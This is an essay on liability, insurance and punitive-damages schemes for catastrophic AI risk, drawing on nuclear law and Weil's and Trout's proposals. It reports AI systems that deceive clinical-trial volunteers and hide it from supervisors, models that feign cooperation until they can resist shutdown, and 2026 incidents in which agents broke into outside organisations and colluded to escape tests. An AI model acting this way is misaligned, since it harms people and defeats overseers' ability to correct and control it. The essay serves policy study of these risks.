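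The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the second layer as a form of self-insurance by the industry. Owners pay into it only if an accident costs more than the $500 million covered by the first layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says a federal court must approve a plan for setting priorities before payments exceed 15% of the pool. The three layers total slightly more than $16 billion.

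In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near planned reactors in North and South Carolina challenged the cap on liability for a nuclear accident, then $560 million. The trial judge ruled it unconstitutional, partly because it might leave victims without full compensation and encourage carelessness. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling. It held that Congress could reasonably limit liability to encourage nuclear power, and that in return victims got a guaranteed fund, faced fewer legal defences from the operator, and had Congress's promise to consider further help.

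The Court didn't think the cap would make operators careless, because they still had to satisfy the licensing authorities and an accident would wreck their own plants. Neither reason applies well to AI. The United States doesn't license frontier models, and a developer could cause a disaster elsewhere without damaging its own data centres.

Abolishing a liability cap doesn't increase what the defendant can pay. Japan makes nuclear operators strictly liable without limit. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, claims far exceeded what the operator, TEPCO, could pay, and the government had to keep it solvent. Compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, or tens of billions of dollars. Claims from the same accident in the United States could have far exceeded the Price-Anderson pool.

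The pool gives each nuclear plant owner a reason to care about the others' safety, since an accident at one plant can cost all of them money. The industry also polices itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024), the institute helped remove two of a utility's top executives by telling the company's board and the regulator that the executives had ignored its warnings.

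Nuclear insurers also inspect plants and charge more for those with problems. Trout's 2025 study cites a 1981 analysis that calculated from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of reactor operation. A leading government study had estimated once in 20,000 years. A later review of accident records supported the insurers' figure.

That is an impressive result, but insurers achieved it while taking on only a small part of the risk. Trout finds that the most they will cover has hardly risen since 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

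### A similar scheme for AI

In his 2024 paper, Trout proposes adapting this arrangement to frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, a business that had used its model. The law would cap developers' liability and require them to carry insurance.

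Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what developers pay, so even a capped liability would put more money at stake than unlimited liability without insurance, provided the cap is well above a company's assets and insurance is compulsory. He doubts that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would lead developers to take more care, and thinks it would only make them do less. That is an odd objection if the activity remains very dangerous even when companies are careful, because doing less may then be the best precaution.

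Exclusive liability helps insurers work out how much they could owe, because they don't have to cover the developer, its customers and its suppliers for the same disaster. But a business that connects a model to a power grid would have less reason to be careful.

Trout also expects insurance to correct a bias in the AI race, where the developers that move fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. An insurer would charge these developers now for a disaster they consider unlikely, and would probably charge more because the odds are so uncertain.

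The largest difficulty is finding anyone to provide the cover. A $200 billion cap is ten times Trout's later estimate of what insurers would cover for one company. A single claim of that size would use up almost a fifth of the roughly $1.1 trillion that American property and liability insurers hold in reserve capital. The nuclear industry's solution would also be harder to copy. To raise the same $15 billion as 95 reactors, five AI developers would have to promise $3 billion each, and they might have to pay it just as a disaster was driving investors out of the whole industry.

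### When do insurers reduce risk?

Insurers can reduce risk by inspecting a company, charging it more for bad practices or refusing to cover it. Some cyber insurers, for example, require customers to log in with more than a password. Trout, who works for an AI insurer that did not fund the research, tries to explain in a 2025 study why this succeeds in some industries and fails in others. Insurers do best when a few large customers face rare, severe accidents, because it is then worth studying each customer closely. They do worse when criminals cause the losses, when claims arrive decades later or when the technology changes quickly. Frontier AI has some features of both kinds of industry.

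Liability insurers, unlike regulators, can save money either by preventing accidents or by helping their customers avoid blame for them. Trout says some insurers have helped customers avoid blame, and argues that strict liability makes this less attractive because it leaves less to dispute in court. Under negligence, a single insurer covering the whole industry might even prefer low safety standards, since its customers could meet them easily.

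This complicates Ramakrishnan's argument. Negligence has a modest advantage when a company is uninsured and has limited assets. If the company must carry insurance, strict liability may be better, because the insurer can no longer defend against a claim by showing that its customer met the usual standard.

Trout warns that a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little. If it applied to thousands of businesses, set the minimum cover at only about $100 million and allowed exclusions for catastrophes, insurers would mostly compete to sell cheap policies for everyday errors. The largest companies would buy cover from insurers they owned, which would do almost nothing to restrain them.

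He would instead require only the few companies at the frontier to carry at least about $2 billion each in insurance against named catastrophes, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. They could not use their own subsidiaries as insurers. He expects the ordinary market to fail if a policy must cover much more than $500 million, so the government would press developers to set up a jointly owned insurer. If the developers refused, the government could make insurance companies share the risk.

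A $2 billion policy may be too small to change much. An insurer, like the company, ignores losses beyond what it can pay. On Ramakrishnan's figures, upgrading from the basic programme to the advanced one would save the insurer $10 million in expected claims and the company $25 million. The upgrade costs $40 million, more than their combined saving, so they would still prefer the basic programme. With a $20 billion policy, the insurer's saving would rise to $100 million and the upgrade would be worth it. Trout's requirement might still help by creating an institution that studies the danger, but the policy would have to be much larger before the insurer had a strong reason to act on what it learned.

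Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied insurance against cyberattacks, doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. Trout concedes that this would be difficult, but replies that even a crude premium, based on how much a company does and where its models are used, would discourage the company from expanding too quickly.

Insurers have a mixed record with new dangers. Trout finds that they usually price a danger reasonably well once they recognise it, even with little data. Before the 11 September 2001 attacks, most American commercial policies covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold relative to the amount insured. Insurers are aware of the risk that people could lose control of an AI model, but they have no past disasters to help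 them estimate how often it would happen.

### What insurers cover now

Most insurance policies have no terms about AI. Trout reports that brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI problems seen by 2025, such as chatbots giving false information. Insurers call this "silent AI" because they may be covering a risk they never considered or charged for.

Some insurers have begun to remove AI coverage from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An insurer that adopts one can refuse to pay for certain injuries or losses caused by generative AI. Other insurers have written their own exclusions, while a few specialists have started to sell policies that expressly cover AI.

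These changes mainly affect everyday claims, because companies already had little cover for an AI catastrophe. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit how much an insurer pays for a single mistake, even if it injures thousands of people. A company whose model shut down a national power grid would therefore have to pay most of the damages itself.

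### Precautions that serve two purposes

With enough pooling, insurance might cover harms of tens of billions of dollars. But no policy covers extinction, and an insurer that would never face a claim has no reason to charge for the risk. Trout accepts this, and expects insurance to reduce extinction risk only if it leads developers to prevent smaller catastrophes with similar causes.

Some precautions would serve both purposes. Detecting an escaped model quickly and shutting it down could prevent a billion-dollar cyberattack and might also stop the first stage of something much worse. Teaching a chatbot to refuse requests for malware, however, could prevent many insured losses without making the developer any better at controlling a model that deceives it.

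Suppose a developer can afford only one of two precautions, each costing $30 million. One would prevent $100 million of expected claims. The other would halve the chance of extinction but prevent no claims. An insurer would insist on the first, and the developer could not then afford the second.

A good claims record could also mislead insurers. If a model cooperated with its developer until it was capable enough to resist being shut down, insurers would see years without a serious claim and might lower their premiums while the danger grew. A government could charge developers for the risk that insurers ignore, but it would have to estimate that risk without claims data.

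## Can damages for a near miss replace damages nobody could collect?

Insurers have no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, so Gabriel Weil wants courts to charge for it when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The court would award the victims ordinary damages for their injuries and add punitive damages for the larger disaster the company had risked.

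In Weil's main example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a dangerous drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 each in harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost was $2 billion (0.002 × $1 trillion). Divided among the hundred victims, this would give each $20 million in punitive damages, on top of $100,000 for their injuries.

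Weil treats this as a near miss because the company could not have known that its system would fail in such a limited way. A system with more ambitious goals, or a better understanding of its situation, might have behaved well until it had a chance to do far more damage.

### How the formula divides the bill

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

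*S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)*

- *S* is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- *N* is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, judged when the company trained or released the system.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's ordinary damages.
- *CT* is the total payable harm that the company's conduct could be expected to cause.
- *EP* is the elasticity of the uncollectable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, meaning how far precautions against that injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If a precaution halves both, the elasticity is 1. If it halves the expected injury but cuts the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2.
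- *EA* is the average elasticity for all the payable harms.

In the clinical trial, each plaintiff suffered a hundredth of the payable harm and all the injuries had the same cause, so each receives a hundredth of $2 billion, or $20 million. Suppose instead that the system deceived only 50 of the patients and injured the other 50 by miscalculating a dose. Preventing deception might reduce the risk of catastrophe much more than preventing arithmetic mistakes. If the elasticities were 1 and 0.2, the average would be 0.6. Each deceived patient would then receive about $33 million and each of the others about $7 million, for the same total of $2 billion.

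The formula is meant to make companies reduce the larger danger. A precaution that lowered the chance of catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1% would save the company $1 billion in punitive damages, even if just as many patients were hurt. One that halved the number of patients hurt without making a catastrophe less likely would save $5 million in ordinary damages and nothing in punitive damages.

The elasticities affect only who gets the money. If every elasticity were a tenth as large, the awards would not change, because the formula uses only their relative sizes. A company whose system had caused only dosing errors would still owe the full $2 billion, although those errors revealed little about the risk of a catastrophe. A court would need a separate rule to decide whether an injury was a near miss.

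### Putting a price on extinction

Existing tort law could set absurdly low damages for human extinction. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, Weil explains that a dead person's estate can claim for losses before death, such as hospital bills and pain, and relatives can claim for their own losses. In almost every state, neither claim covers what the person's life was worth to her. If everyone died instantly, there would be no bills, no pain and no bereaved relatives, so the damages would be zero. Weil doubts that any court would apply the rules so literally, but he wants legislatures to let families claim for the value of the lost life.

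At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, before counting future generations. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would therefore have an expected cost of $80 billion. Weil imagines a company with the same chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. If the company ignores the risk to everyone else, the gamble has an expected value of $50 billion. If it has to pay $80 billion for the risk, it does better to wait for safer methods.

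An $80 billion award is large enough only if a near miss is certain to happen. If the chance of one is one in ten, the company's expected payment is $8 billion. The award would have to be $800 billion for the expected payment to match the risk, and hardly any company could pay that.

Weil's formula produces the larger figure if *CT* is the harm expected in advance. A one-in-ten chance of $10 million in injuries makes *CT* $1 million, so if the injuries happen, the plaintiffs' combined *CP* is ten times *CT* and they receive ten times *N*. But Weil also suggests that a jury could estimate *CT* from the harm the system actually did. *CT* would then be $10 million and the award $80 billion, a tenth of what deterrence requires.

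More generally, the award must equal *p* × *V* ÷ *q*, where *p* is the probability of extinction, *V* is the price of extinction and *q* is the probability of a near miss. The table shows the largest risk that the scheme could fully charge for if extinction is priced at $80 quadrillion.

| Most the company could pay | Near misses needed for every extinction | Largest risk covered if a near miss is certain | Largest risk covered if a near miss has a one-in-ten chance |
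|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 8 million | One in 8 million | One in 80 million |
| $100 billion | 800,000 | One in 800,000 | One in 8 million |
| $1 trillion | 80,000 | One in 80,000 | One in 800,000 |

Weil said on AXRP that liability insurance seemed to be available only up to around $10 billion, though his paper assumed a limit of $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and let companies raise it by showing that they could buy more cover.

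Even within these limits, punitive damages can cover many serious disasters. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, they can cover a harm 1,000 times the largest insurable one. With $10 billion of insurance, they could cover a $10 trillion disaster, or about a million deaths. He accepts that with only ten warning shots per catastrophe, the scheme would probably not deal with the most extreme risks.

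For extinction, the scheme works best when the risk is already tiny. A chief executive who expected a 5% chance of extinction would owe $4 quadrillion after a near miss, even if the near miss had been certain. Reducing the risk to 1% would lower the damages to $800 trillion, but her company would be bankrupt either way. Even at Richard Posner's much lower price for extinction, the damages for a 5% risk would be $30 trillion.

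### What American courts would allow

Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness. Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove either against an AI developer, and he would drop the requirement. He argues that punitive damages should make up for whatever ordinary damages leave out, which can be a lot even when the defendant was careful. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument about defendants who often escape being sued. Courts have not adopted it, partly because many judges see punitive damages as a way of condemning bad behaviour, and it seems odd to condemn a company that did nothing careless.

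The Constitution also limits the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the insurer had refused to settle car-crash claims against Curtis Campbell for the $50,000 limit of his policy, and a jury found him liable for more than three times that. He and his wife sued State Farm, and the Utah courts awarded them $1 million in ordinary damages and $145 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court overturned the punitive award. It set no fixed limit, but said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the ordinary damages would satisfy due process.

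Weil wants the company in the clinical trial case to pay $2 billion, which is 200 times the ordinary damages. Nine times the ordinary damages would be $90 million, less than 5% of that amount. But the Court left room for higher ratios when an especially outrageous act causes only a small loss, which could allow a larger award for a near miss if the company had behaved outrageously.

*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a more serious obstacle. An Oregon jury awarded the widow of Jesse Williams, a smoker, $821,000 in compensatory damages and $79.5 million in punitive damages. Her lawyer had asked the jurors to think of all the other Oregon smokers who had died. The Supreme Court held that a jury may consider harm to other people when deciding how badly a defendant behaved, but may not punish the defendant for injuring people who are not part of the case.

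Nearly all the harm in Weil's formula falls on such people. If a person's life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of death costs her $10. A hundred plaintiffs could therefore together claim $1,000 of the $80 billion total for their own exposure to extinction.

*TXO v. Alliance* (1993) gives plaintiffs their best argument. TXO, an oil company, had used a worthless claim to challenge Alliance's rights to oil and gas. Fighting the challenge cost Alliance $19,000, and a jury added $10 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court upheld the award, and the main opinion compared it with the millions Alliance could have lost if the scheme had worked. The opinion also quoted a West Virginia court's example, in which a jury could order a man who fired wildly into a crowd to pay thousands of dollars even though he broke only a $10 pair of glasses.

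The gunman's case is the kind of near miss that interests Weil. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls Weil's use of punitive damages unprecedented. That is true of Weil's formula but less true of the basic idea. But in *Philip Morris* the Court said that the potential harm that counts is harm to the plaintiff. The owner of the glasses can argue that the bullet might have killed him, but he can't collect for the danger to the rest of the crowd.

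A plaintiff in an extinction case would have died with everyone else, so a generous judge might count the full $10 million value of her life as potential harm. At nine times that amount each, a hundred plaintiffs would receive $9 billion, still only about a ninth of the $80 billion. Even this calculation treats a one-in-a-million chance as nearly certain. TXO, by contrast, had been trying to cause the loss that the Court counted against it.

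Weil expects legislatures to be more useful than courts. A statute could remove the recklessness requirement and warn companies about the awards in advance, which he thinks might satisfy the Supreme Court's concern about fair notice. But a warning would not answer the objection in *Philip Morris*, which is about whose injuries a jury may punish a company for. A legislature would have a better chance if it made the payment a civil penalty owed to the state, because the state represents everyone the company endangered. Courts would then ask whether the penalty was grossly disproportionate to the offence.

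A statute would also have to remove other obstacles. Many states cap punitive damages. California, where several leading developers are based, does not let companies insure against them, because insurance would remove most of the punishment, so a company there would have to pay any award from its own assets. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, adds that developers could move to countries with weaker rules, and that American plaintiffs might then struggle to enforce judgments against them. Punitive awards would be even harder to enforce, since the highest courts of Germany and Japan have refused to enforce American ones.

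### The 2026 break-ins as trial cases

Two incidents in 2026 look like the near misses that Weil had in mind. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu.

The owners of the computers are the obvious plaintiffs, but they may have little to claim for. Ramakrishnan writes that tort law offers no redress when a model repeatedly gets into a database without causing data loss or tangible damage, even if the owner spends heavily on investigating the threat. He cites *Intel v. Hamidi*, a 2003 case in which a former employee emailed thousands of Intel's staff. California's supreme court rejected Intel's claim because the emails had not harmed its computers.

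A federal hacking statute lets some victims recover the cost of responding to an intrusion. But it requires intentional or knowing misconduct, so a victim would have to persuade a court that the model could break the law or that the developer intended the break-in. The statute also provides for compensation and court orders, not punitive damages. Ramakrishnan wants courts to create a new duty on developers to take care that their models don't behave this way. Without that duty, *CP* may be zero, and the formula then yields nothing however dangerous the model was.

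Suppose a court did recognise such a duty, and a victim had spent $2 million on security experts. If the models had carried a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, the formula would add $80 billion, or 40,000 times the ordinary damages. A single-digit ratio would allow at most $18 million.

The victim would also have to connect the break-in to a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored, which is very different from trying to kill everyone. But supposedly isolated agents had worked together to attack an outside company, and better isolation and monitoring might also help against a model with more dangerous aims. The Anthropic incidents may be weaker cases, because configuring a test correctly stops a model from accidentally entering someone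 else's network but does less to stop one that is trying to escape the test.

Even good evidence of a link might produce a small *N*, because the formula measures only the danger of the system that caused the injury. Weil would assess any modified version separately. The break-ins alarmed people largely because of what a more capable successor might do. A jury that followed the formula would have to ignore that successor, even though the same company was probably already working on it.

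The break-ins would matter more in a later case. Weil wants juries to judge *N* by what the developer knew or should have known when it acted. If a company tested a stronger model behind the same barriers after a break-in, it would have much more reason to expect trouble than it had the first time.

### Disasters that give no warning

A model that can overpower its developers might give no sign of danger beforehand. Weil accepts that punitive damages would do little about such a model, and suggests that governments may then need to approve models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

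He argues that the scheme doesn't need many near misses. If a statute announced the rule in advance, fear of a damages award could make companies careful before anyone was hurt. He also thinks some dangerous models would reveal themselves, for example by trying to take over too early because they expected to be retrained. Another model might care only about finishing a clinical trial and not mind getting caught afterwards.

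But companies could also make near misses less likely without reducing the risk of extinction. Suppose a company can pay at most $100 billion, and its model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. If a near miss is certain, the company expects to pay $80 billion. If training the model to avoid small misdeeds cuts the chance of a near miss to one in ten, the award should rise to $800 billion. But the company can pay only $100 billion, so its expected payment falls from $80 billion to $10 billion, even though extinction is just as likely.

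Weil recognises this danger, which is greatest with a model that behaves well to avoid being shut down. Training such a model to be more cautious could remove the only evidence on which its developer could have been sued.

### Reasons not to look

Developers have reasons to prevent danger, but also reasons to avoid finding evidence of it. Ramakrishnan explains that when a company tests its product and records a risk, future plaintiffs can use that record as evidence of what caused their injuries. The record also helps them prove that the company knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same incentives, but regulators can order them to run tests. The United States has no comparable regulator for frontier AI, and developers have most of the relevant knowledge.

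Under Weil's scheme, a safety researcher who wrote that a model had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would give plaintiffs the basis for an $80 billion claim. The scheme also covers risks that the company should have known about, so ignorance would not be a complete defence. But proving what a company would have found in a test it never ran is much harder than quoting its report.

Outsiders will discover some incidents anyway, as Hugging Face did. A victim might still agree to keep quiet in a settlement. Weil suggests that perhaps not all the punitive damages should go to the plaintiff, which makes sense when she has lost $100,000 and the award is $20 million. But if most of the money went to the state, she would be better off settling privately for a few million than going to trial.

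Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add damages when a developer failed to discover and disclose an incident, or failed to hire competent independent investigators. They could also make directors personally liable if a catastrophe followed. He doubts these measures would be enough, and would rather have a regulator require the investigations beforehand.

He also warns that a company expecting a ruinous judgment may take bigger risks. Suppose a company has $50 billion and expects to owe $80 billion for a near miss. It can release another model with a 20% chance of making $100 billion and an 80% chance of losing $40 billion. The company would normally refuse, because it would lose $12 billion on average. But if it expects the judgment, it has a reason to accept. If the release succeeds, it can pay the judgment and keep $70 billion, and if the release fails, it goes bankrupt, as it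 would have anyway. Large near-miss awards could therefore encourage a developer facing bankruptcy to rush out risky models unless a court also restricted its work while the case continued.

### Asking a jury for the probability

The jury would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Weil proposes that experts start by listing ways a model could cause a catastrophe. For each, they would test how likely the model is to have the necessary capability and how likely it would be to use it. If a model had a 1% chance of being able to shut down the national power grid, and a 0.1% chance of doing so if it could, the risk would be one in 100,000. If the harm were valued at $1 trillion, that risk would add $10 million to *N*. The total would be a minimum, because the experts might have missed some ways a catastrophe could happen.

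Weil replies to critics who think this hopeless that any policy on AI risk requires an estimate of the danger, even an unstated one, and that a jury would have seen how a particular system failed. These are good points about whether to act, but damages require much more precision than most safety rules do. A regulator might sensibly require better security whether the risk of extinction was one in a million or one in a billion, but a jury would have to award $80 billion in the first case and $80 million in the second.

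Weil adds that juries' mistakes don't matter as long as they don't systematically favour one side, because companies respond to the average award they expect. This reply fails when companies can't pay the larger awards. Suppose the correct figure is $80 billion, but half of juries would award nothing and the other half $160 billion. The average award is correct, but a company that can pay only $100 billion expects to pay $50 billion on average.

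The economist Robin Hanson has proposed limiting juries' discretion with a checklist of features that might allow an AI system to kill everyone. The jury would multiply the damages by a fixed factor for each feature it found. If the factor were ten, three features would multiply the damages by a thousand. Weil considers the weight given to each feature arbitrary and points out that many features are matters of degree, such as how far a system can improve itself. He would let a legislature adopt a fixed formula if someone devised a good one. A simple formula would at least make awards easier to predict, though companies would learn to design their models around the checklist.

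### Charging before the training run

Trout would rather collect the money before anything goes wrong. He doubts that courts could find harms closely related to extinction or estimate the connection consistently. He also expects occasional punitive awards to give companies such a confusing signal that they might prefer to spend on lawyers rather than safety.

In Trout's scheme, a government insurer would charge developers a compulsory fee for each training run above a certain size, based on experts' estimates of the disaster risk from a run of that size. Trout acknowledges that neither a government nor a company could pay for extinction, so for that risk the "insurance" is really a tax. It resembles the tax on risk that Heidi Hurd described.

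Charging the fee before training solves part of Weil's problem. The fee for a one-in-a-million risk is $80 billion whether or not a near miss would have followed, so the insurer doesn't have to charge $800 billion to make up for the risks that produce no near miss. A developer that can't pay the fee can't train the model. At a 5% risk of extinction, the $4 quadrillion fee would work as a ban, whereas the same sum in punitive damages would only bankrupt the developer after it had taken the risk.

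The insurer would still need a believable probability. Trout suggests regularly surveying independent experts and the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own estimate and predict what others will answer. They earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If respondents expected 10% of the group to choose "one in 10,000" but 25% did, that 25% would earn a bonus. In theory, people do best by answering truthfully if they expect most others to do the same.

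Developers would want to report low risks to keep their fees down. To counter this, Trout proposes ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, making sure that most respondents are independent, and fining anyone who colludes. Developers could also reveal how worried they were without disclosing technical secrets.

The fees could pay for safety research through a matching scheme that rewards projects with several backers. Under the usual formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The scheme makes sense for research that benefits the whole industry, because each company would otherwise prefer its rivals to fund it.

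Weil objects to taxing AI because two models of the same size can carry very different risks, unlike two tonnes of carbon dioxide. He adds that if a government could measure each model's danger in advance, it could decide whether to allow the model instead of taxing it. Trout criticises the old nuclear fees for depending only on a plant's power output, but his own sample survey question describes a model by the amount of computing power used to train it. Unless the insurer also asked about each company's precautions, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one.

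The survey method also rewards unexpected agreement rather than accuracy. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against a record of past human extinctions. If experts shared the same mistaken theory, the survey results could reflect that mistake, and every developer would be charged the wrong price. Trout says that the method needs more testing in practice. It would at least give developers a price before they started training, and they could challenge it before a catastrophe happened.
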